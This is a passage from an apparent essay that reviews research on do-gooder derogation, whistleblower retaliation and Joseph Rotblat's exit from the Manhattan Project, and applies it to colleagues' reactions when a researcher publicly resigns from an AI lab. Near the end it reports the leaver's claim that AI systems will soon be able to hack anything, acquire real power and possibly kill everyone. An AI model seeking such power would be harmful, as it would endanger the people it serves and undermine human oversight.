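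The post's other calculation is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone having done something wrong. It estimates each study's power from its reported results, then subtracts a penalty if the studies succeeded more often than expected at that power. For the three lineup studies, the estimated power was 63%, but all three counted as successes by the paper's own lenient standard. The resulting score of 0.26 is well below the 0.5 at which the analyst would expect a replication to succeed. The self-affirmation study alone scored 0.74, so someone who had read only that study would have expected it to replicate.

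### What later research supports

No meta-analysis of do-gooder derogation appears to exist. A rough average of the four lineup comparisons, weighted by sample size and including Holubar's, gives a d of about 0.7 for participants' preference for the obedient person. This estimate is probably too high, because three of the four comparisons come from the original paper and the independent one is the smallest.

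The later experiments most similar to Monin's original ones come from his own group. The vegetarian surveys by Minson and Monin and the 2016 lineup experiments both supported the idea that people resent the reproach they expect. They are useful because they tested the idea with different materials and, in the vegetarian surveys, with far more people. But they aren't independent of the original work, and a research group can carry the same habits and blind spots from one study to the next.

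Research on diet offers some outside support. *Moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans* (Dolan, 2021) describes a study in the journal *Appetite* in which meat-eaters were less inclined to associate with vegetarians and vegans, partly because they saw them as moralistic. This supports the claim that people dislike those who seem to be judging them. It doesn't show that eating meat makes people more sensitive to that judgment, which would require a comparison with people who have no stake in the matter, and they are hard to find when the subject is food.

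Larger replications of related effects have had mixed results. In *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues repeated a 2001 study by Monin and Dale Miller on moral credentials, the idea that people who have shown themselves to be moral feel freer to do something questionable afterwards. They found no consistent effect among 932 participants. This doesn't refute do-gooder derogation, which is a separate phenomenon, but it is a reason to be wary of small studies from that period, even ones that seemed convincing.

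Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, were more successful in repeating a finding from another group. Observers judge a choice less ethical when it serves both charity and profit than when it is purely selfish. The researchers found this effect again in a preregistered study of 501 people, having committed to their plan in advance. The observers had no misconduct to defend, so people can think less of a do-gooder without feeling accused. Even strangers might therefore think less of a researcher who leaves an AI lab on principle and then founds a competing company.

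### How much confidence it deserves

The claim that people dislike those they expect to judge them is fairly believable, with support from several kinds of study and at least one other research group. The claim that people turn against a rebel because they took part themselves is less well supported. It rests mainly on three experiments by one group, with 226 people in total. It's probably more likely to be true than false, because the pattern appeared in all three, but the published effects are almost certainly too large. The evidence for self-affirmation as a remedy is weak, with only one small success and one botched repeat from the lineup.

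In the Stanford course, the median effect fell from 0.61 in the original studies to 0.28 in the replications. If the resentment of rebels is about that size, a d of 0.3 is a sensible guess for AI labs until someone measures it there. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a colleague who stayed would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the leaver about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no resentment. The effect at a lab could be larger, because the leaver is a close peer and the stakes are much greater than in a burglary puzzle. But an effect of 0.3 would be almost invisible in a handful of public posts, and it is too small to justify calling any individual engineer hostile.

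## What causes the resentment, and what weakens it?

Resentment of people who quit on principle could have several causes, and each would call for different advice to a researcher drafting a resignation letter. If colleagues feel judged, gentler wording might help. But it won't do much to reduce resentment among colleagues who are annoyed by the researcher's sudden fame or think the resignation is a publicity stunt.

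### The moral-threat account

The usual explanation of do-gooder derogation is that people are defending themselves against a moral threat. It has four steps, illustrated here with an imagined pretraining researcher at Anthropic on the morning after Coxon resigned.

1. The researcher sees that someone with the same job and the same information has refused to continue.
2. The researcher assumes that Coxon looks down on the people who stayed.
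3. The researcher wants to feel like a good person, and this has just become harder.
4. The researcher decides that Coxon is self-righteous or naive. His opinion then matters less, and the researcher feels better.

The third step hurts because, as Minson and Monin point out, people overrate their morality even more than their competence. One student in their vegetarian survey ended with the comment "Vegetarians, eat whatever you want to eat; no one cares", then told vegetarians to stop giving other people grief about food. No vegetarian had criticized the student during the survey, which had only asked what vegetarians would think.

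The process can stop at any step. The researcher may think Coxon's job was quite different from their own, or know him well enough to be sure he doesn't look down on anyone. They may be so confident in their reasons for staying that his opinion doesn't bother them. Or they may feel guilty and decide to leave too.

### Experiments that switch the threat on and off

*The threat of moral refusers for one's self-concept* (Cramwinckel, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people resent those who act on principle because they feel threatened by them. Participants tasted a sausage and then learned that someone else had refused to taste it, for either a moral or a non-moral reason. Only the reason differed, but participants disliked the moral refuser more. Their cardiovascular responses also showed signs of threat.

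Participants who had cleaned their hands before hearing about the refusal didn't react this way, perhaps because washing made them feel morally clean. But in a student thesis from Utrecht University, *The underlying effect of physical cleansing in a moral threat situation*, people who cleaned their hands first disliked the moral refuser more than people who cleaned them afterwards or not at all. Since the 2008 self-affirmation result also failed to replicate, nobody has yet found a dependable way to protect people against the threat in advance.

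In *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen (2018) varied both the reason for a good deed and the observer's involvement in it. They told people about grocery stores that sell food without packaging, then asked only half of them to sign an online petition for more such stores and share it on social media. They deliberately made this sound like a chore, and 84% of those asked declined.

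Everyone then read a Facebook post by Tim, an invented student who had signed the petition either to help the environment or to save money. Those who had declined also read a reminder that Tim, unlike them, had chosen to sign. The table shows how the 214 people in the analysis rated him from 1 to 7.

| | Tim signed for the environment | Tim signed to save money |
|---|---|---|
| People who had declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
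| People who had received no request | 5.65 | 4.98 |

People who had declined a request liked Tim less when he had a moral reason (d = 0.59), while people who had received no request liked him more (d = 0.76). Those who had declined were also less satisfied with themselves after reading the environmental post than after reading the money-saving one (4.92 versus 5.55). Tim's reason made no significant difference to the others' satisfaction with themselves.

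This is the closest thing to an independent test of the reversal that Monin and colleagues reported in 2008, and it makes the reversal more believable. But the involvement was much milder. Ignoring a petition is a failure to do good, whereas the lineup participants, like researchers who stay at AI labs, had actively done what the rebel condemned.

The study also shares some weaknesses with the men-only lineup study. The researchers left out 19 people who agreed to sign, but they could not identify who would have agreed in the group that received no request. They measured satisfaction after participants had rated Tim, so it's hard to be sure that feeling bad caused the low ratings. Even the lowest average, 4.41, was slightly favourable. Ratings in that group varied much more (standard deviation 1.52) than among those who had declined and read the money-saving post (0.54).

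Bolderdijk and colleagues doubt that fear of Tim's disapproval explains their results, since participants never met him. They think he reminded people of a moral failing they already half-recognised. This differs from Minson and Monin's view that people resent the judgement they expect from others. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't ask participants what Tim would think of them, and people can easily imagine disapproval from a stranger on Facebook.

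Whether a researcher leaving an AI lab can weaken colleagues' resentment depends on its cause. Telling colleagues that they aren't being judged can help if they resent an imagined judgement, but no reassurance will help much if the resignation itself reminds them of their own doubts.

### When people agree with the person who refused

The sausage tasters had no objection to eating meat, whereas many people at AI labs share some of the departing researchers' fears. Research on people who act against their own beliefs may therefore apply better to them.

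Cramwinckel, Van den Bos and Dijk (2021), in *Evaluating others if they stand up for their moral convictions*, ran two such experiments, with 207 and 204 participants. They asked students who supported gay rights to write an essay against gay rights, and the students then learned that someone else had refused on moral grounds. The students thought well of the refuser. In the first experiment, some students had instead written an essay in favour of gay rights, and they admired the refuser no more than the others did.

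The students who had gone against their beliefs thought less of themselves, though in the second experiment this happened only when they expected the experimenter to read their essay. In a Dutch-language paper, Cramwinckel, van den Bos and colleagues (2013) similarly concluded that people who share a refuser's values admire the refuser and feel worse about themselves.

The 2008 speech study found the opposite. Its participants had also argued against their own opinion, yet they rated the rebel far below the obedient person. The results may differ because the essay experiments had no obedient person to rate. The students may have admired the refuser and still preferred someone who had gone along with the task as they had. The essay experiments were several times larger, but the first had about 50 people in each group and could have missed a modest effect of taking part.

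If the essay results apply to AI labs, a researcher who stays but agrees with Coxon about the danger might admire him and feel worse about staying. Those feelings might lead the researcher to sign a petition or raise the matter with a manager. A colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated would be more likely to find Coxon irritating.

### Telling people that you mean well

If people resent the contempt they imagine, they should be more receptive to critics who explain why they are speaking up. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2024) tested this in two small experiments, reported in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*. Participants who had said they cared about giving money to people in need repeatedly divided an imaginary €20 between themselves and a charity. Whenever they were selfish, they received a one-word verdict on their character,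 such as "uncooperative".

The verdicts supposedly came from either ingroup members, who tended to share money the same way as the participant, or outgroup members, who didn't. Some critics said they wanted to help and reminded participants that they considered donating important. Others made remarks such as "I seem to be a better person than you are". The rest gave no reason.

The first experiment had 44 participants. When critics gave no reason, participants rated the intentions of outgroup critics 0.74 points lower than those of ingroup critics on a seven-point scale. The gap was only 0.13 points, and no longer statistically significant, when critics gave a reason. Participants also rated the verdicts 0.25 points fairer when the critic wanted to help than when the critic claimed to be superior.

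The second experiment, with 34 participants, found even smaller differences. Saying "I want to help" made a verdict seem about a tenth of a point fairer, compared with boasting or giving no reason. In both experiments, average fairness ratings were around 2 out of 7, so people still thought the verdicts were unfair.

Participants considered verdicts given without a reason just as unfair as verdicts from people who openly claimed to be better. They may have assumed that critics who didn't explain themselves also felt superior. A researcher who leaves a lab and says nothing about former colleagues, hoping not to offend them, could get the same reaction.

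Rösler and colleagues asked participants whether the criticism was fair, not whether they liked the critic, so they didn't measure derogation directly. It's also unclear whether a leaver belongs to the ingroup or the outgroup, since Coxon went from colleague to outside critic overnight. Rösler and colleagues mention earlier research in which outgroup critics met less hostility when they admitted to having the same faults as the people they criticised, and someone who has spent years training models can honestly admit that.

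### Competition for reputation

*No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021) argues that people can resent generosity because it lowers their own standing. Reputation depends partly on comparison. If one person in an office starts bringing in homemade cake every Friday, colleagues who bring biscuits begin to look stingy.

The best evidence comes from public goods games, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter adds to the pot and divides it equally. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of everyone else's. In some versions, players can then pay to fine each other. They mostly fine people who contributed little, but some also fine generous players they have just profited from, which researchers call antisocial punishment.

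Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran these games with 16 groups of participants around the world for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Some groups fined high contributors as much as low ones, while others fined only the low ones. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves, unlike students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich. Herrmann and colleagues found that weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law predicted this behaviour.

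The effects of punishment also depend on the rules of the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in the standard game. But when the lowest contribution determined what everyone received, participants punished each other less, and punishment increased contributions.

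Raihani and Power give three reasons to think reputation is involved. In Parks and Stone's version of the game, players could vote to expel someone, and they often chose the most generous player. One voter explained, "He makes us all look bad". In another study, people who weren't playing rarely punished the generous. In a third, antisocial punishment was most common when someone was assessing the players as possible partners for a later game.

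The third result is a problem for the idea that moral threat is purely private, because guilt shouldn't depend on whether others are watching. Still, the two explanations are hard to separate, because a player who says that someone makes everyone look bad may be worried only about what others think, or may also feel bad.

The reputational and moral threat explanations make different predictions about AI labs. If colleagues resent a leaver because they are worried about their own reputations, the angriest should be those with the most to lose from looking irresponsible, such as well-known alignment researchers or executives who give interviews about safety. A little-known pretraining engineer should mind much less. If the cause is moral threat, that engineer should mind a lot.

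### Breaking the norm

People may also just dislike anyone who does something unusual. If so, colleagues would be about as annoyed with someone who left a lab and publicly complained that it was too cautious.

The best evidence for this is that people punish selfishness more when it is rare. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth et al., 2024) found this pattern in two experiments with 544 and 495 participants. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by being selfish, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. They faced a new partner in each round and could pay to fine that partner. A computer controlled the partners, who cooperated 60% of the time for some participants and 40% for others.

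Both participants who cooperated and those who had just been selfish were more likely to fine selfish partners when most partners cooperated. This suggests that people sometimes enforce a norm they have broken.

In both experiments, selfish participants fined cooperative partners more when cooperation was common than when it was rare. The differences were small but consistent, and they are evidence against the idea that people punish whatever is unusual. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that being selfish is more embarrassing when most people are behaving well, and that the embarrassed person takes it out on the partner.

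If this result carries over to AI labs, the people who stay could become more resentful as more of their colleagues leave, because one resignation is easier to dismiss as eccentric than ten. This is quite speculative, since no lab is close to having most of its researchers resign over safety.

### Disloyalty

Researchers who stay at a lab might accept everything a departing colleague says about the dangers and still feel betrayed. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) observes that groups often vilify dissenters as traitors, although dissent can also come from people deeply committed to the group. For example, a researcher who resigns from Anthropic may be the one who took its safety mission most seriously.

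According to a well-known theory called subjective group dynamics, people judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, because the member damages the group's image. This would explain why stayers might be angrier with Coxon than with a professor who said much the same. Many of the original studies were tiny, including one that compared two groups with only 28 people in total, though textbooks often present the effect as robust.

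Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, looked for the effect in six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. In three, Americans read about American or foreign basketball fans starting a fight at the Olympics. In another, French students judged a homophobic person who was either close to their own age or 50. In the last two, French participants answered questions about someone who always thought they were right and was either a member of the participants' own group or an outsider.

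On average, participants judged ingroup and outgroup offenders almost identically (d = −0.01). The published 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.06, but it seems it was calculated as if several answers from the same person came from different people. Correcting for this could make the interval nearly twice as wide, but it would still include only small differences.

These experiments count against the general theory, but none of them involved a principled refusal. An American who starts a fight in the stands embarrasses other Americans but doesn't leave the group and publicly explain why. Bonetto and colleagues also tested mostly loose groups, such as nationalities and age groups, and people may feel much more attached to a team they have worked with for years. So we still don't know how much disloyalty contributes to the resentment when someone resigns. Retaliation by employers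 doesn't answer this either, because a company may have practical reasons to punish someone who goes public.

### Suspicion of mixed motives

People also think less of a good deed when the person doing it seems to benefit. They can even judge that person more harshly than someone who benefits without helping anyone, which is called the tainted altruism effect. Alcala and colleagues replicated it with 501 people, who read about a department-store owner who wanted good publicity. Some read that he donated millions to a children's hospital to get it, and others that he spent the money on advertising. On a nine-point scale, they rated him 5.28 for the donation and 6.76 for the advertising (d = 0.84), even though only the donation helped children. They also thought he was more deceptive when he donated.

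A short reminder of the alternative reversed the result. The owner's rating for donating the money rose to 6.56 when participants read that he could have spent it on advertising, and his rating for advertising fell to 5.58 when they read that he could have donated the money. People seem to compare a charitable act with perfect generosity unless someone points out the selfish alternative.

Coxon left two months before he would have collected his first shares, and people who know this should be slower to accuse him of opportunism. Raihani and Power's review supports this, reporting that people judge helpful acts more favourably when the helper makes a personal sacrifice. It also reports that people who advertise their good deeds seem less generous, which may count against a researcher whose resignation thread goes viral.

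Suspicion can't explain why people who took part in something react differently from those who didn't, because someone with no stake in AI can be just as suspicious of a leaver's motives. It could explain a lot of hostility from the public, though, which is easy to mistake for do-gooder derogation.

### Predictions about a resignation, and the cost of softer wording

Moral threat and competition for reputation best explain resentment among researchers who stay, since both predict that a person's own involvement affects their resentment. There is stronger evidence that people dislike mixed motives, but this applies to everyone, not just those who stay. The case for norm-breaking as a cause is weak, and disloyalty is mostly untested. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a researcher publicly resigns from an AI lab.

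| Explanation | Who should object most | What they should object to | Would softer wording help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral threat | stayers whose jobs resemble the leaver's | the implication that staying is wrong | probably a little, though some will imagine a reproach anyway |
| Competition for reputation | people known for being responsible, such as safety leads and executives | the admiration the leaver receives | only if it leads to less publicity |
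| Norm-breaking | anyone used to people leaving quietly | the unusual exit, whatever the reason | yes, if it makes the exit look ordinary |
| Disloyalty | employees most attached to the lab, whatever their job | criticising the lab to outsiders | yes, if it shows commitment to the lab's mission |
| Mixed motives | anyone, including the public | fame, money or a better job gained by leaving | not much; an obvious sacrifice should help more |

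A leaver can soften a resignation without withdrawing the accusation, by saying that they want to help or by admitting their own part in what they now condemn. Coxon could have written, "I trained these models for three years, and I was wrong to do it." Raihani and Power describe a study in which people thought better of someone who admitted their failings than of someone who criticised others and then behaved just as badly. Bolderdijk and colleagues suggest that a vegetarian who eats meat once a year might be less threatening than one who never does, though they didn't test this.

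They also suggest saying that a choice works for you and that other people should make their own decisions. That would probably reassure colleagues more than anything else, but it would undercut a principled objection to an AI lab. If the lab's way of building superintelligence endangers everyone, working there isn't a matter of personal preference. An executive could wish such a leaver well and carry on as before, because the leaver would have made no criticism for the company to answer.

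A leaver who softens the wording by dropping the moral reason might please colleagues but lose support among the far larger number of people who don't work at AI labs. In the petition study, people who had received no request liked Tim more when he gave a moral reason. Blunt criticism may also hold people's attention better. In Rösler and colleagues' second experiment, brain recordings from 21 people suggested that they paid more attention to verdicts from critics who claimed to be superior than to verdicts from helpful critics, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

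Colleagues who resent and insult the leaver may also become less willing to listen to the warning. Minson and Monin speculated that the reverse might happen, but Bolderdijk and colleagues describe a 2016 study of shoppers who had chosen not to find out about the working conditions of the people who made their clothes. These shoppers disparaged people who did find out, calling them boring, and afterwards felt less angry at unethical companies and were less willing to support ethical alternatives. If AI researchers behave like those shoppers, needlessly insulting them would make a slower pace harder to achieve.

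How gently a leaver should write therefore depends on whom they most need to persuade. A leaver who wants former colleagues to demand changes from inside the lab has good reason to be kind to them and to admit to having done the same work. If the main aim is to get governments to act, the leaver can worry less about hurt feelings at the lab, and would lose more by calling the resignation a personal choice.

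## How have other workplaces treated people who refused, reported or quit?

Employees who object to something at work often suffer for it, but most of the documented harm comes from managers, who usually have ordinary reasons for punishing objectors. There is much less evidence about colleagues, and hardly any of it shows whether colleagues treat objectors coldly because they feel judged by them.

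### Objecting to a shared task

*When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman and colleagues, 2016) applied Monin's idea to the workplace in three experiments. All the participants had gone along with something questionable, and the experiments tested whether their reaction to an objector depended on the objector's rank.

In the first experiment, 239 working adults recalled a time they noticed a coworker doing something unethical and did nothing about it. Theft was the most common example, followed by rude or degrading treatment and sexual harassment. Participants then rated another colleague from the same occasion. The researchers chose at random whether participants had to rate someone who took a stand or someone who also kept quiet, and whether that person had to be senior or junior.

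The second experiment adapted the burglary lineup to hiring. The participants, 186 full-time employees, chose a hotel manager from three candidates. The profiles made the white man look best qualified and matched unflattering stereotypes of the Black man and the white woman. After choosing the white man, participants read the answers of someone who had either also chosen him or refused to choose and called the task offensive.

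In the third study, 134 students worked online in what they thought were teams of four, though their teammates were a computer script. The students had to advise a furniture company on whether to sell handmade rugs, and the briefing mentioned that rug makers often use child labour. Towards the end, some students got messages from a teammate who refused to finish because of the child labour, and others from a teammate who had finished as instructed.

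The table shows how warm participants thought the person was, from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Junior, went along | Junior, objected | Senior, went along | Senior, objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered colleague | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| Hiring task | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Team task | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |

In the two staged tasks, objectors of either rank seemed much colder than people who went along, but the gap was at least 40% smaller for senior objectors. Wellman and colleagues label these gaps d, although they are points on the rating scale. In standard deviations, the gap in the team task is about 1.8 for junior objectors and 0.8 for leaders.

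The researchers' explanation is that people expect those in charge to speak up and juniors to get on with the job. In the first experiment, participants thought a colleague was warmer when the colleague's behaviour seemed reasonable for someone of that rank. This held even after the researchers controlled for how much participants thought the colleague liked and respected them, so expected rejection can't fully explain the result.

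The senior person didn't have to be the participant's own boss. In the hiring task, a high-level job somewhere in the hospitality industry was enough. Wellman and colleagues also tested giving the objector expertise instead of formal authority. Expertise helped in the same way, but less. Many AI researchers likewise have a lot of specialist knowledge and nobody reporting to them.

### What teammates wrote to the objector

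The team task also measured behaviour, which Monin's experiments hadn't done. Participants spent about five minutes writing feedback they believed their teammate would read. Two coders who didn't know the hypotheses scored each message from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). Messages to junior teammates averaged 1.47 if the teammate had finished the work and 3.48 if they had refused. Messages to leaders averaged 2.06 and 2.60, respectively.

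One participant called the objector "quite selfish" and added, "I doubt you would have a job after this." Another thanked the objector and admitted that everyone had been so absorbed in the rug business that they forgot about the children.

The angry messages may have been about the prize money rather than feeling judged. The researchers had promised $50 to each member of the team with the best report, so a teammate who refused to finish hurt everyone else's chances. But a leader's refusal hurt those chances just as much, so the money doesn't explain why participants were gentler with leaders.

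Few participants wanted to go beyond criticism. They also rated how likely they would be to do things such as bully the person, pressure them or be deliberately unfriendly. On a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7 ("very likely"), no group's average reached 2.

When participants rated colleagues they remembered, objecting made no overall difference to warmth ratings. Participants rated junior objectors about half a point below juniors who kept quiet, but rated senior objectors above seniors who kept quiet. The penalty for juniors is not robust, because it shrinks to a quarter of a point and loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out how well participants had got on with the colleague beforehand.

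Real colleagues may have fared better because most of them were confronting somebody else, such as a thief, and the participant had only stayed silent. Wellman and colleagues suggest that the staged objectors also seemed unfriendly because they refused to do something the study required. Like the staged objectors, researchers who quit AI labs reject work that their colleagues are still doing. But their colleagues know them personally, as the participants in the first experiment knew the people they remembered.

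None of the three experiments included uninvolved observers, so they can't show that going along with something makes people harsher towards an objector. Observers might have been just as annoyed by a team member who dropped out at the last minute.

### Punishment from managers

Research on whistleblowers covers real careers and much harsher treatment. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 studies of what followed a disclosure, and the reported rates of retaliation vary widely. Near and colleagues, whose research included employees at an American military base, found that 37% of identified whistleblowers had suffered retaliation, such as a poor appraisal or verbal harassment. Rothschild and Miethe found that 69% of the whistleblowers in their sample had lost their jobs or had to retire. Of the 92 whistleblowers Kenny and Fotaki studied,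 63% were dismissed, and 62% ended up demoted or in more menial roles.

The higher figures probably exaggerate the risk, because people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem may never think of themselves as whistleblowers or volunteer for a study of whistleblowers. The review also covers less research than it appears to, because Edirisinghe and colleagues excluded 656 papers from journals that weren't on an Australian list of business publications.

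In the meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They concluded that a whistleblower's circumstances at work might predict retaliation better than their personal characteristics or the type of wrongdoing. Those circumstances can include both a vindictive boss and an unfriendly team, so the finding doesn't show who was responsible for the retaliation.

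They also found that personal characteristics, circumstances and the type of wrongdoing were more closely related to people's intention to blow the whistle than to whether they actually did. That is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people how they would treat a whistleblower.

Dismissals and demotions are poor evidence of do-gooder derogation because managers have many other reasons for them. A company that fires an accountant for exposing fraud may want to stay out of court, and the manager who fires the accountant may have committed the fraud. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that retaliation tends to be more extensive when the wrongdoing is serious or the wrongdoer is powerful, as one would expect if people were retaliating to protect themselves.

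### Coldness from peers

If colleagues resent whistleblowers for making them feel judged, it should show up in smaller things, such as who stops saying hello. Researchers have mostly asked whistleblowers about this, not their colleagues. Of the 34 studies in the 2025 review, 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective and one took that of peers or other bystanders. *Peers* (Djawadi, Plaß and Schäfers, 2023), a review of research on colleagues and internal whistleblowing, similarly notes that earlier reviews had rarely considered what colleagues do after someone blows the whistle.

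One study covered by Edirisinghe and colleagues did separate retaliation by managers from retaliation by peers. The researchers surveyed 72 South Koreans who had exposed wrongdoing to the media or the authorities and had stayed in their jobs, at least at first. Managers mostly punished them through their work, especially by monitoring them excessively. Peers mostly ignored or excluded them, typically at least once a week.

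The best predictor of how often colleagues bullied a whistleblower was how often managers did. This link may be inflated, because the whistleblowers answered both sets of questions themselves, sometimes years later, and people recalling a miserable period may remember everyone as horrible. But it suggests that many colleagues were following the boss's example or were afraid to be seen with the whistleblower. Whistleblowers whose colleagues understood their reasons reported slightly less bullying. Support from the government or campaign groups made no measurable difference.

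Some employees don't report misconduct because they fear retaliation from coworkers. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a global median of 15% of employees who saw misconduct and didn't report it gave this as a reason.

People can also dislike whistleblowers without having done anything wrong themselves. *Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers* (Curtis, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments in which participants imagined being a coworker who witnessed a theft and then saw someone report it. In both, participants were more willing to ostracise the whistleblower than the thief.

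Do-gooder derogation doesn't predict this, at least if the participants saw themselves as uninvolved. Curtis and colleagues found that participants' moral judgement of each act affected how much they liked the person, which affected how willing they were to ostracise that person. Many people seem to think telling on a colleague is itself wrong. Curtis and colleagues quote General MacArthur, whose parents taught him "never to lie, never to tattle". A researcher who resigns over a lab's official strategy isn't reporting a colleague for stealing, so this disapproval may matter less unless they also reveal private conversations.

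Monin thinks that do-gooder derogation explains part of the coldness toward whistleblowers. Interviewed for *Do-gooder derogation and the competition to be moral*, an article in the student magazine Buzzsaw, he distinguished between resistance by people whom the revelations directly affect and rejection by bystanders who had failed to act. He argued that someone who speaks up implicitly tells those bystanders that "they failed to do their moral duty". *The role of whistleblowers in protecting the safety and integrity of the food supply* makes a similar suggestion about colleagues who knew of wrongdoing and kept quiet. It also lists other reasons for hostility, including suspicions that whistleblowers are disgruntled, disloyal or after a reward.

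Monin's claim is plausible, but he was applying his theory to whistleblowers, not reporting a study of them. A fairly easy test, which nobody appears to have run, would be to compare colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing before it was disclosed with colleagues on the same team who hadn't. If Monin is right, those who knew should be colder toward the whistleblower, even after allowing for how much each group had to lose.

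### Leaving instead of complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can complain and try to change it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. An engineer uses voice when she argues with her manager about safety, and exit when she quietly takes a job at a university.

Someone who resigns from an AI lab and publicly explains why is using both what Hirschman called exit and what he called voice. He recognised that leaving an organisation doesn't always end a person's interest in it, because some organisations affect everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and may have good reason to keep arguing from outside. A researcher who believes a former employer could endanger the world is in much the same position.

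Managers can't use most of their usual punishments on someone who has left. A company can't demote a former employee or give them a bad appraisal, though it can still threaten legal action or refuse a reference. Colleagues can't exclude them from lunch. If resentment depends on regular reminders, it should fade after the person leaves, and they can no longer block a project that the rest of the team wants to finish.

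There are also reasons to expect more resentment. Somebody has to take over the leaver's work, which is annoying whatever the reason for leaving. Misunderstandings also become harder to clear up when people no longer work together. A worried colleague can still phone the leaver, but can only answer a public accusation by arguing in public, possibly with the employer's lawyers watching.

The evidence doesn't show which of these effects is stronger. Studies of retaliation can easily miss people who resign, and the South Korean researchers excluded whistleblowers who had quit shortly before or after their disclosure. They started with 143 people and kept 72. No researchers seem to have asked the staff who stayed what they thought of a colleague who resigned on principle. The closest substitute is the rug experiment, in which a teammate objected to a shared task and abandoned it, but participants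 had known that teammate for only a few minutes.

### Joseph Rotblat and the bomb

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. It also says that he was accused of spying, that his belongings mysteriously went missing, and that he was forbidden to tell fellow scientists why he was leaving. Rotblat's own account, *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), makes it unlikely that this was a group turning on a moral rebel.

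Rotblat had joined because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico, he stayed for a time with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day fighting Germany.

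Rotblat also talked with the physicist Niels Bohr, who was worried about a nuclear arms race. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat thought he no longer had a reason to stay, and asked to return to Britain.

When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. The only true part was that Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe. The meetings had nothing to do with the project and Chadwick had given permission for them, but they broke a security rule.

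The agents' dossier included dates and details of conversations that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box of his research notes and letters vanished from a train between Washington and New York. He never got it back, but he doesn't accuse anyone of taking it.

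The suspicion of Rotblat came from intelligence officers, not from physicists whose work he had refused to continue. The officers already had a thick dossier on him when Chadwick approached them, so they had presumably started it before they knew about his objection. A foreign scientist who broke security rules and then asked to leave during a war would probably have alarmed them whatever his reasons.

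As far as most of Rotblat's fellow scientists knew, he had gone home because of his wife, so they had no reason to resent his leaving as a moral judgment on those who stayed. Chadwick knew the real reason and stayed with the project himself, yet he let Rotblat stay with him in Washington and helped him put the box on the train. Rotblat describes no hostility from colleagues, and he later met some of them again at the Pugwash Conferences, which he helped to found to bring together scientists worried about nuclear weapons. But he was writing 40 years later and may have forgotten or left out a few unpleasant remarks.

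We therefore can't tell from this case how Los Alamos would have treated someone who resigned openly. If Rotblat's colleagues had known his reasons, some would have been right to suspect that he disapproved of them. He wrote that the scientists with a social conscience were a minority. Most of that minority wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers. The majority, in his view, had no moral scruples about the work and were happy to let others decide how to use it. But he didn't claim to be much better, and said he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

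## Do colleagues who stay at AI labs turn against those who leave?

There is little public sign that colleagues who stay turn against those who leave. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, three researchers who still worked there backed much of his account, and the chief executive reportedly agreed with more of it than not. This is weaker evidence against the theory of do-gooder derogation than it appears, because the three researchers all worked on safety, not on pretraining as Coxon did, and they could agree with him about the danger without agreeing that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

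### What Coxon wrote

Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September, and CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of their text. He first said that he had resigned and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He then wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the people building them sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this wasn't a marketing stunt, and added that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private.

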